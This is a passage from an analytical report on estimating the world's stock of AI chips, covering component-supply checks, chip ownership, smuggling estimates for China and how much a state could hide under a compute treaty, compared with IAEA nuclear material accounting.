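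Idle capacity may account for some of the CoWoS residual. Epoch AI's figure is the number of wafers TSMC could package, which may be more than it did package. In mid-2025, there were reports of excess inventory for CoWoS-S, the older version of the process, while the CoWoS-L that Blackwell needs was still scarce. Idle CoWoS-S lines would increase the residual without adding any chips. Idle capacity is a weaker explanation for HBM, because Epoch AI measures HBM supply by revenue, so the memory was sold.

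Epoch AI doesn't model the inventories of Google and Amazon, because their manufacturing partners hold the parts. Memory waiting to go into TPUs and Trainiums would therefore appear in the residual. Patel and colleagues describe a similar gap for logic. In 2023, TSMC kept almost finished H100 wafers on its own books, so they counted as neither TSMC's revenue nor Nvidia's inventory.

The residual is sensitive to model error because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Goldman Sachs estimated the 2025 HBM market at $36 billion, $1 billion more than Micron did, and using that figure would raise the residual from $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. If Nvidia paid $17 per gigabyte instead of $15, its memory would have cost about $3.2 billion more than the estimated $24.3 billion, which would remove almost the entire residual. TrendForce's shares for the same four designers add up to 95%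 of HBM, compared with Epoch AI's 90%, which would halve the residual.

The bound also depends on the supply estimate. If factories made more memory than Epoch AI estimates, the residual and the bound are both too small. At 20%, the upper end of the interval above, the leftover memory would be enough to make B200s totaling more than 5 million H100e.

### Why the check is only partly independent

The model estimates how much memory and packaging the four designers used by starting from the same sales figures it is supposed to test. If Epoch AI has undercounted Nvidia's chips, the estimate will be too low, and the memory and packaging in the uncounted chips will appear in the residual as unassigned supply. Only the supply figures and the conversion factors add new information.

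This makes the test one-sided. With 90% of HBM accounted for, the four designers could have made at most 11% more chips than estimated before running out of memory, assuming the same mix of chips and correct supply figures. The test sets no similar lower limit, because if they had made 30% fewer chips, more memory would have been left over, and an analyst could have attributed the difference to other buyers.

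Company disclosures have revealed two large errors in the sales estimates, and the component check would probably have caught neither. Epoch AI's count of Blackwell chips through October 2025 was about 460,000 lower than Jensen Huang's. At 14.4 chips per wafer, the uncounted chips required 32,000 CoWoS wafers, or 5% of the 2025 supply, and about 4% of the HBM. Both amounts are smaller than the residual.

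The other error was an overcount of Trainium2s. In January 2026, Epoch AI listed 2 million for 2025, but the component model now uses about 1.1 million. Each Trainium2 has roughly as much memory as an H100, so at $15 per gigabyte the extra 900,000 would have needed $1.1 billion of HBM. That would have raised the four designers' share of the supply from 90% to 93%. Assuming the same spread that gave a 5% chance of exceeding the supply, that chance would have risen only to about one in eight, which is hardly enough to reject the 2 million estimate.

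Comparisons with other analysts' estimates are also mixed. JP Morgan's estimate of Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 was 192,000 wafers, less than 3% above Epoch AI's. For Google's chips in 2025, another firm's estimate of 80,000 wafers is close to Epoch AI's 81,000, but JP Morgan's is 96,000 and counts all of Broadcom's wafers, which may include some for Meta. The close matches support Epoch AI's conversion factors, provided that the analysts didn't rely on the same industry sources.

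### How the check changes in 2026

TSMC's packaging capacity is becoming a less reliable limit on the number of AI chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia turned to the packaging company Amkor for H200s intended for China, and that Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's alternative to CoWoS to different degrees. *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (SemiMedia, 2025) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need 595,000 wafers in 2026, of which TSMC would process about 510,000. Counting only TSMC's share would miss about 14% of those wafers.

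Forecasts of total supply also vary. Morgan Stanley expected worldwide demand of 1 million wafers in 2026, while DIGITIMES put capacity at 1.313 million, including processes similar to CoWoS. For TSMC alone, DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, just below the 90,000 to 110,000 in Epoch AI's model.

The conversion from wafers to chips will also need new parameters. Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia's 595,000 wafers to yield 5.4 million chips, or about nine per wafer. At the B200's ratio of 14.4 chips per wafer, they would yield 8.6 million. Part of the difference may come from other products, since the forecast also mentions Nvidia's Vera central processor.

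Logic wafers, by contrast, are becoming more useful as a check. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process (N3). Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, including wafers for central processors and networking chips. But uncertainty about how many wafers go to other users would still affect the count. They estimate that a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for 1.5 million TPU v7s, or 3.5 million H100e, if there were enough memory and packaging.

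As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's component data ended with the fourth quarter of 2025, so the check doesn't cover the roughly 12 million H100e that chipmakers sold in the first half of 2026.

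## Known owners, missing chips and smuggling

Sales and component data give a rough total for the world's AI chips, but they don't show who has them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) divides the total among the largest owners. Epoch AI calculates that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71% of the tracked computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The database counts chips by owner rather than user, so chips that OpenAI rents from Oracle count as Oracle's.

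The 71% includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums, and the five companies' share of Nvidia's chips alone is lower. Nvidia had sold about 14 million H100e by the end of 2025, and the table shows how Epoch AI splits them. The percentages for CoreWeave, xAI and China are Epoch AI's H100e estimates divided by 14 million.

| Owner of Nvidia chips | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five large cloud companies | about 60% | Nvidia's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates, capital spending |
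| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | 6% | Its own figures for chips and power capacity |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 4% | Capacity of its data centres in Memphis |
| Official customers in China | 3% | Revenue from chips designed for China |
| Everyone else | about a quarter | What remains after subtraction |

The last row represents about 3.5 million H100e with no identified owner in public data. Many probably belong to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. Others belong to government-backed projects outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" and which brought in 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025. The row also includes Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Most of these owners presumably know where their chips are but have never published a count.

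The last row is a remainder, so errors in the other rows carry over into it. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that about half of its data centre revenue came from "large cloud service providers". Epoch AI thinks this phrase excludes Meta, which buys about 13% of the chips, while "hyperscalers" includes it. An analyst who confused the two terms would misattribute about an eighth of a year's sales. A five-percentage-point error in the five companies' combined share would move 700,000 H100e into or out of the last row. The Oracle bookkeeping error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected in April had inflated the row by even more.

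### Inventories and delivery lags

Some chips look missing only because they haven't reached their owners yet. Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude Nvidia's inventory, which was valued at $21 billion at the end of 2025. That value is based on production cost, estimated at $6,400 per B200, so every $1 billion of finished chips would be about 156,000 B200s, or 395,000 H100e. Although part of the $21 billion is for components and unfinished products, an inspector who compared the factories' output with the owners' lists would still find a large gap, even if nobody had hidden a chip.

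Chips also take time to start operating after Nvidia sells them. Nvidia records the revenue when it delivers to its direct customer, often a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. That company still has to build the servers and ship them to a data centre, where installation can take weeks or months. Nvidia sold about 3 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If the average chip took five weeks to go from sale to operation, about 1.1 million H100e would have been sold but not yet operating at the end of the year.

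Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025, based on the company's reported power capacity of 850 megawatts. It then added the chips that CoreWeave would already have bought for capacity due to open in the next five weeks, which brought the total to 852,000. Counting only running machines would have missed about 8% of CoreWeave's chips. Epoch AI makes only a limited adjustment of this kind for xAI, so its xAI figure is probably too low, and the missing chips are counted under "everyone else".

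A second count a few months later could help distinguish delayed chips from diverted ones, because the delayed chips should have arrived by then. But this works only if inspectors can recognise individual chips. Otherwise, the gap would look the same, because newer chips would be in transit.

The country where Nvidia makes a sale is also a poor guide to where the chips end up. Customers based in Taiwan accounted for around 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its fiscal year to January 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data centre revenue from these customers was for end users in the United States and Europe.

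### How smuggled chips reach China

Smuggling to China is the best-studied case of AI chips that aren't where sales records list them. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or possibly a few thousand, and expected larger operations to follow. The April 2025 restrictions on the H20 gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

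CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) retells a case that the news outlet The Information uncovered. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect the chips. The chips went to China some weeks later.

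Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia recorded the original sales. Smuggling changes only which country has them. The central estimate of smuggled computing power, 660,000 H100e, is about 3% of the world's stock. That is well within the error of the world total, so nobody could detect smuggling on this scale by comparing worldwide production with worldwide sales.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two models to estimate how many chips are smuggled. One starts with cases in which chips left the legal supply chain, and the other starts with the black market inside China. Almost every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

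### The diversion model

Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for 89% of the computing power. In one, US prosecutors allege a scheme to divert Supermicro servers, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. In the other, journalists have reported a gap of about 111,000 H100e in the stock of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The next largest case involves about 10,000 H100e.

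The model adjusts these cases for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

**smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

For the Supermicro case, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is weaker, it uses a range from none to all of the missing chips. It also reduces the total by about 20% to account for inaccurate reporting. At the midpoint of each range, the 282,000 H100e in the cases fall to about 150,000.

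The detection rate has a much larger effect. Epoch AI's median of about 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), not on data about chip smuggling. Epoch AI argues that investigators are more likely to detect chip smuggling than some other illicit trade, because catching a repeat smuggler can also expose earlier shipments.

The table divides both the adjusted and the unadjusted case totals by different detection rates.

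| Detection rate | If 150,000 H100e in the cases reached China | If all 282,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 600,000 | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 250,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 350,000 |

The middle column is close to the full simulation's median of 530,000 H100e. The simulation's 90% interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million, and most of that width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

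Epoch AI gives two upper bounds for this rate, 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote. The simulation probably used 60%, because the footnote gives a median of 24.5%, which is the geometric mean of 10% and 60% and therefore the median of a lognormal distribution with that range. An upper bound of 80% would give a median of 28%. The choice changes the low end of the table by about 60,000 H100e and does not change the high end.

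The detection rate has to be the share of smuggled chips detected, which could differ greatly from the share of smugglers caught. If investigators find the biggest operations most easily, they may have uncovered most of the chips while missing most of the smugglers. But a single undiscovered operation as big as the alleged Supermicro scheme could add as many as 141,000 H100e to the total.

### The resale model

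The other model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI takes both ranges from CNAS. Wall Street Journal reporters had found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips and reached 25 of them. CNAS assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers, and that the average seller handled between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

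Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year per seller, gives 118,000 chips. The lowest values give fewer than 8,000, and the highest give 1.8 million.

The press reports that CNAS compiled suggest an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, which is the bottom of CNAS's range. At that rate, 75 sellers would have handled 15,000 chips. CNAS allowed for much higher sales because journalists had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the largest smugglers may avoid reporters. The resale estimate therefore depends mostly on how many very large sellers there are. The Financial Times later described one such company, Gate of the Era, which reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips between April and July 2025.

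CNAS also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual GPUs. Where sellers said how much stock they had, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for the server listings and 400 for the individual GPU listings. If every listing had the average stock, the sellers would have had about 98,000 GPUs in total. CNAS doesn't put much weight on this figure, because some listings are probably fake and large deals are unlikely to appear on public websites.

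In adapting the CNAS model, Epoch AI let each seller's volume vary separately, widened the 2025 range to 20–200 sellers, and allowed for larger volumes while the United States was blocking H20 sales. It also assumed that sellers whom journalists could find handle about 82% of smuggled chips, and increased the estimate to account for the rest. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

### Combining and comparing the estimates

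Epoch AI combines the models by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion model. The table compares the results with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The CNAS row uses Epoch AI's conversion to H100e.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, diversion | 2024–2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
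| Epoch AI, resale | 2024–2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |

The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than the bottom of either model's own interval, because a low draw from one model is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. Averaging makes sense if the models' errors are independent. But five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's resale evidence, and some of the chips that the Financial Times saw on sale in 2025 may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. If one model is right and the other wrong, it would be better to draw from one of them at random, which would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

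The three organisations' estimates aren't independent either. Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's inputs. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and added 312,000 H100e for 2025, which it estimated with a simulation similar to CNAS's. It counted all 140,000 chips in CNAS's median estimate as H100s, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were less powerful A100s. Applying Epoch AI's conversion to the 2024 chips would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e.

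Epoch AI and ChinaTalk also both relied on the Supermicro case, which US prosecutors announced in March 2026. After the announcement, ChinaTalk's median estimate of the computing power smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median for that year is 480,000. Epoch AI estimates about 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more computing power, because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the more powerful Blackwells.

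CNAS's 2024 model may have given too little weight to the kind of operation that now dominates the evidence. The model included a scenario in which a cloud company in Southeast Asia acts as a front, ordering between 10,000 and 100,000 GPUs a year and sending some of them to China. But it assigned only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route in 2024. Megaspeed and the buyer of the Supermicro servers would both fit this description if the allegations about them are true.

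### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

The suspicions about Megaspeed come from comparing its purchases with the chips in its data centres. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, cited by the Thai news outlet Thairath, show that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, including about 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves a gap of about 50,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing GPUs amount to 111,000 H100e, assuming that 80% of them were B200s.

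Megaspeed rejected the allegations and said it followed US export controls, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* notes that Nvidia had said it found no evidence of diversion.

The missing GPUs could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia hadn't catalogued. The two counts may also have used different units. Suppose Megaspeed had 36,000 Hoppers and 50,000 Blackwells, and the import figure counted each Blackwell as two GPUs, as Jensen Huang did in 2025. The import figure would then be 136,000 GPUs and the catalogue total 86,000, even if no chips were missing. These numbers are hypothetical, but they fit the published figures, including the share of Blackwells.

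The US Commerce and Justice Departments said in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 that a criminal investigation of Megaspeed was under way, but disclosed no charges (Mint, *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*). The Commerce Department later added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*). Singapore is still examining whether the company broke Singaporean law.

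Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysian officials have spent months trying to find out whether any of the hardware left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that it had. Megaspeed announced on 12 November that it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs, but it hasn't disclosed how many it owns.

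The Tom's Hardware article *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that a data centre operator removed Megaspeed as a tenant. Some of Megaspeed's chips may therefore have moved since Nvidia catalogued them, and finding all the equipment may now take longer.

### What courts have established

Most of the chips in Epoch AI's case table are still the subject of allegations. The table below gives the status of four cases as of late November 2026.

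| Case | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company | One guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 GPUs missing | Investigations, no charges disclosed |
| Aperia, Singapore | 917 servers sold to two companies | Charges against people and companies |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160.8 million of chips bought or sought | Guilty pleas |

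In the Supermicro case, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro itself. The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and Alibaba, the alleged recipient, denies receiving the servers (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

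The quantity is also uncertain. Prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China, but Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly identifies only $510 million of servers that arrived there, in April and May 2025. At the same price per unit of computing power, those servers would amount to 29,000 H100e, compared with the 141,000 in the case table.

Prosecutors in this case also say that Sun helped set up dummy servers for a US official to inspect in December 2025, when the real ones were already in China. The conspirators allegedly used hair dryers to remove serial-number labels from the real servers, then put the labels on the dummies. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes smugglers copying serial numbers for the same purpose. An inspector who checks only the labels could therefore count chips that aren't there.

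Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Using the larger figure would overstate the smuggling by a factor of about three. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that, according to the plea agreement, reached China.

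Tom's Hardware reports that Singapore has charged five people and six companies in the Aperia case. If each of the 917 servers held eight GPUs, they contained about 7,300 in total, but Epoch AI's table lists roughly 10,000 for Aperia. The latest charges concern whether the buyers had reason to suspect a crime, so a conviction wouldn't necessarily show where the servers are now.

### China's total stock

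Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had legally bought or produced about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips gives the following totals.

| Smuggling estimate | Legal and domestic | Smuggled | Total in China | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 million | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
| Median | 1.2 million | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
| High | 1.2 million | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

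The 1.2 million is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's estimates add up to 1.36 million H100e. It puts legal imports at about 460,000 H100e (90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000), almost half of it from H20s, and chips made by Chinese companies at 904,000 H100e (interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million). The total is higher mainly because ChinaTalk includes about 160,000 H100e from eight smaller Chinese designers that Epoch AI's sales database leaves out. The largest is Alibaba's T-Head.

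Combining ChinaTalk's figures for legal and domestic chips with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate gives a central total of 2 million H100e. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval is about 1.5 million to 3 million. If the number of smuggled chips were known exactly and matched the median estimate, the top of that range would fall to about 2.25 million. Better figures for domestic production would mainly help raise the bottom.

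A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's estimate cites a Chinese government speech that may provide a rough comparison. The speech put China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second. The comment doesn't give the number format, so the figure could be equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations. Officials may also have left out smuggled chips.

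All these totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which US rules generally allow. ChinaTalk estimates this rented capacity at about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and considers it the least certain part of its count. Including it brings ChinaTalk's total to 2.8 million. Under an agreement, the rented chips would belong in the declarations of the countries that host them.

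Smuggled and rented chips can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed rents capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, according to MEXC. If Megaspeed's missing GPUs are still in the region, they may be part of the rented total, and counting them as smuggled would place them in the wrong country.

ChinaTalk also estimated China's computing power from the needs of its AI companies and again arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Its two analysts worked independently and compared results only at the end. But the second estimate involved even more guesswork and also counts rented chips. An AI model needs the same computing power whether its chips are in Shenzhen or Malaysia, so the agreement between the two totals can't confirm how many chips are in China.

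### Legal exports and new cases in 2026

Chinese companies can now buy some of the chips that smugglers used to supply. In December 2025, President Trump said that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee, as PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* reports. Epoch AI notes that shipments hadn't begun by the end of January 2026.

Legal sales of Hopper chips to China appear to have become substantial since then. Nvidia shipped roughly 80,000 to 110,000 H100e of Hoppers to China in the quarter to October 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 averages 120,000 H100e per quarter, so legal Hopper sales may now be adding to China's stock almost as fast as smuggling did in 2025. Legal sales are much easier to count, because Nvidia reports the revenue. But they don't remove the incentive to smuggle Blackwells, which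 are far more powerful.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate stops at the end of 2025, and more cases have emerged since Epoch published it. The US government says it has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Tom's Hardware reports that prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over B300s, and that US authorities arrested a technology executive in California over $300 million of Nvidia servers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes invoices for $92 million of servers from Supermicro and Dell. Dell says it has no record of the sales.

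New cases can help test the assumed detection rate if they involve chips shipped before 2026. The adjusted case total is 150,000 H100e, so about 450,000 H100e would remain undetected if the rate is 25%, but only 100,000 if it is 60%. If the California and Dell–Supermicro cases had the same ratio of price to computing power as the Supermicro case, together they would involve about 22,000 H100e. That is about 5% of 450,000 and 22% of 100,000, so these two cases can't yet show which rate is closer to the truth.

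## From error bars to the amount a state could hide

The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was probably between 16 and 24 million H100e. The 8 million H100e between those figures is uncertainty about the world total, so it doesn't show how much one state could hide. For that, negotiators would need the **concealable margin**, the number of undeclared chips that the other parties couldn't tell apart from error in their own count of that state's holdings.

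### Why the error in the world total is not the margin

A chip count can be wrong by a large amount even when nobody is hiding chips. Epoch AI's first count of Amazon's Trainium2s included about 1.1 million chips that didn't exist. Undercounts can be harmless too. If the world had 24 million H100e and analysts had counted only 20 million, honest owners would declare the other 4 million and the analysts would correct their estimate.

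Even with a perfect world total, the count for China could be off by hundreds of thousands of H100e, because the total wouldn't show how many chips smugglers had moved there.

The world total limits what one state can have, but only loosely. If inspectors had found 18 million H100e outside China, subtracting these from a world total of 16 to 24 million would leave between minus 2 million and 6 million for China. The direct estimate of China's stock, about 1.5 to 3 million, is much narrower.

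Chips without a publicly known owner are another separate quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100e to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of those owners have probably just never published a count.

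Knowing who owns the chips doesn't rule out concealment either. The public figures for large companies are estimates, so a company estimated to have 1 million H100e might have 1.1 million. Analysts have also traced about 78% of the stock to an owner but have mapped the data centres for only about 44% of it.

### How a false declaration could pass

A state can hide only chips it has obtained. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each if it already had the chips. How much it can hide also depends on how well the other parties know what it has obtained.

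Suppose the other parties will accuse a state of cheating only if its declared and retired chips add up to less than the lowest credible estimate of what it acquired. A state that wants to cheat can then declare just enough chips to reach that number and hide the rest:

**concealable margin = chips actually acquired − lowest credible estimate of chips acquired**

In the earlier example, a state has an estimated 1 million H100e, with an interval from 700,000 to 1.4 million. If it really has 1 million, it can hide 300,000 without arousing suspicion. If it has 1.4 million, it can hide 700,000, and if it has only 700,000, it can't hide any. The other parties don't know the true figure, so they have to plan for a hidden amount anywhere from zero to 700,000.

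The margin also depends on how willing the other parties are to risk a false accusation. With a 90% interval, there is a 5% chance that the true figure lies below the bottom of the range, so that even a complete declaration would look too small. They could lower the cut-off to reduce that chance to 1%, which would increase the margin from 300,000 to about 420,000 if the errors follow a bell curve.

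### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. States that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material. As Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check the accounts with their own measurements. The difference between the books and the measurements is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

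**MUF = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock**

A plant that starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 900 should have 600 left. If inspectors measure 592, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kilograms.

Some of this may be plutonium stuck in pipes or lost in waste, and some may be measurement error. If the errors in the four terms are independent, the standard error of the MUF is:

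**σ(MUF) = √(σ²opening + σ²received + σ²shipped + σ²closing)**

Because of these errors, even a plant that has lost nothing will rarely have a MUF of exactly zero. Inspectors have to decide whether a positive figure is too large to be explained by the errors alone.

They also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA uses the **significant quantity**, the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms.

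At a large plant, a small percentage error can be many times this amount. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. For plants of this type, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% of the plutonium processed. At Rokkasho, that would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities.

The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of catching a diversion, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard errors. At Rokkasho, this would be about 260 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure. A 90% interval for a bell-shaped error is also about 3.3 standard errors wide. For chips, the width of that interval is therefore roughly the amount that a state would have only a 5% chance of hiding.

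Checking the books more often helps, but not against every kind of error. In one month, Rokkasho would process about 670 kilograms of plutonium, and a 1% error in measuring that would be less than one significant quantity. But a state could remove a little each month. If the monthly errors are independent, they add up to about 23 kilograms over a year. If one badly calibrated instrument causes them all, they add up to 80 kilograms again.

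The IAEA therefore doesn't rely on accounts alone. According to Baker, inspectors also verify the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance, so a state would have to get material past these checks as well as alter its accounts.

None of this reveals a plant that the state has never declared. According to Baker, the IAEA's earlier inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection, which led governments to strengthen the system, partly by making it easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious sites. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest version, but only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations, and a successful one might still be secret.

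### What would count as a significant quantity of chips

AI has no agreed equivalent of the 8 kilograms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the lowest candidate. Its draft treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But this limit determines which chips inspectors must monitor, and keeping 17 together wouldn't be dangerous in itself.

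Other proposals limit processing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and list two strict speed limits, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 5,000 and 50,000 H100e if the operations are 8-bit. Strict limits on the total computation in a training run vary even more, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

By these standards, a state that hid 500,000 H100e would have 10 to 100 significant quantities. The lower figure happens to match the standard error at Rokkasho.

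The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little over time, but researchers keep finding ways to train AI models with less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that negotiators would have to lower any limit as this happens. A more efficient algorithm could therefore make a tolerable error in the chip count dangerous, even if nobody acquired another chip. One online commenter on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, suggested that the American and Chinese governments could each use such an algorithm in secret, because either could probably build a larger covert project than any outsider.

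### Where chips differ from plutonium

Inspectors can count chips exactly. If a state declares 900,000 chips and shows all of them, the count has no measurement error, whereas an error of even 1% would be 9,000 chips. Each chip can also carry a unique number, so inspectors can check that the chips in a building are the same ones they saw last year. They can't do this with plutonium, because one batch mixes with the next. Both advantages depend on chip numbers that nobody can copy, and smugglers have already moved serial-number labels from real servers to dummies.

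The initial stock of chips is much harder to establish, because the first count would be an estimate, not a measurement. Scher and Thiergart propose starting with declarations and physical inspections, then monitoring the chips continuously. If this worked, later counts could be almost exact, but they would still leave out any chips that the first count missed.

Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. A switched-off chip emits nothing that would identify it.

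Chips also fail, and a state could hide working chips by reporting them as failed. If a state has 2 million H100e and reports 10% of them as failed each year, it removes 200,000 from its accounts. If a tenth of those reported failures are false, it gains 20,000 hidden H100e a year. Plutonium decays too, but so slowly and predictably that inspectors can calculate the loss.

Newer chips also make older ones less important. A hidden stock of H100s will do the same work for as long as the chips last, but it may become a much smaller part of the world's computing power, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in ten years.

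### The margin for three kinds of state

The table uses only public information to estimate the concealable margin for three kinds of state. The margins are calculated from the estimates in earlier sections and are given in H100e at the end of 2025. They aren't evidence that any state is hiding chips.

| State | Estimated holdings | Margin if the central estimate is right | Margin if the true figure is at the top of the range |
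|---|---|---|---|
| Importer with $10 billion of chips | 515,000 | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| China, which also makes chips | 2 million | 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| United States, host of most designers and cloud companies | 16 million | 3.2 million | 6.4 million |

A state that makes no AI chips and has spent $10 billion on imports, half on 2024 Hoppers and half on B200s, would have about 515,000 H100e at Epoch AI's average prices. Customs records show the total value, and inspectors can see which models the state declares. The declared chips should be worth about $10 billion at the prices of the time.

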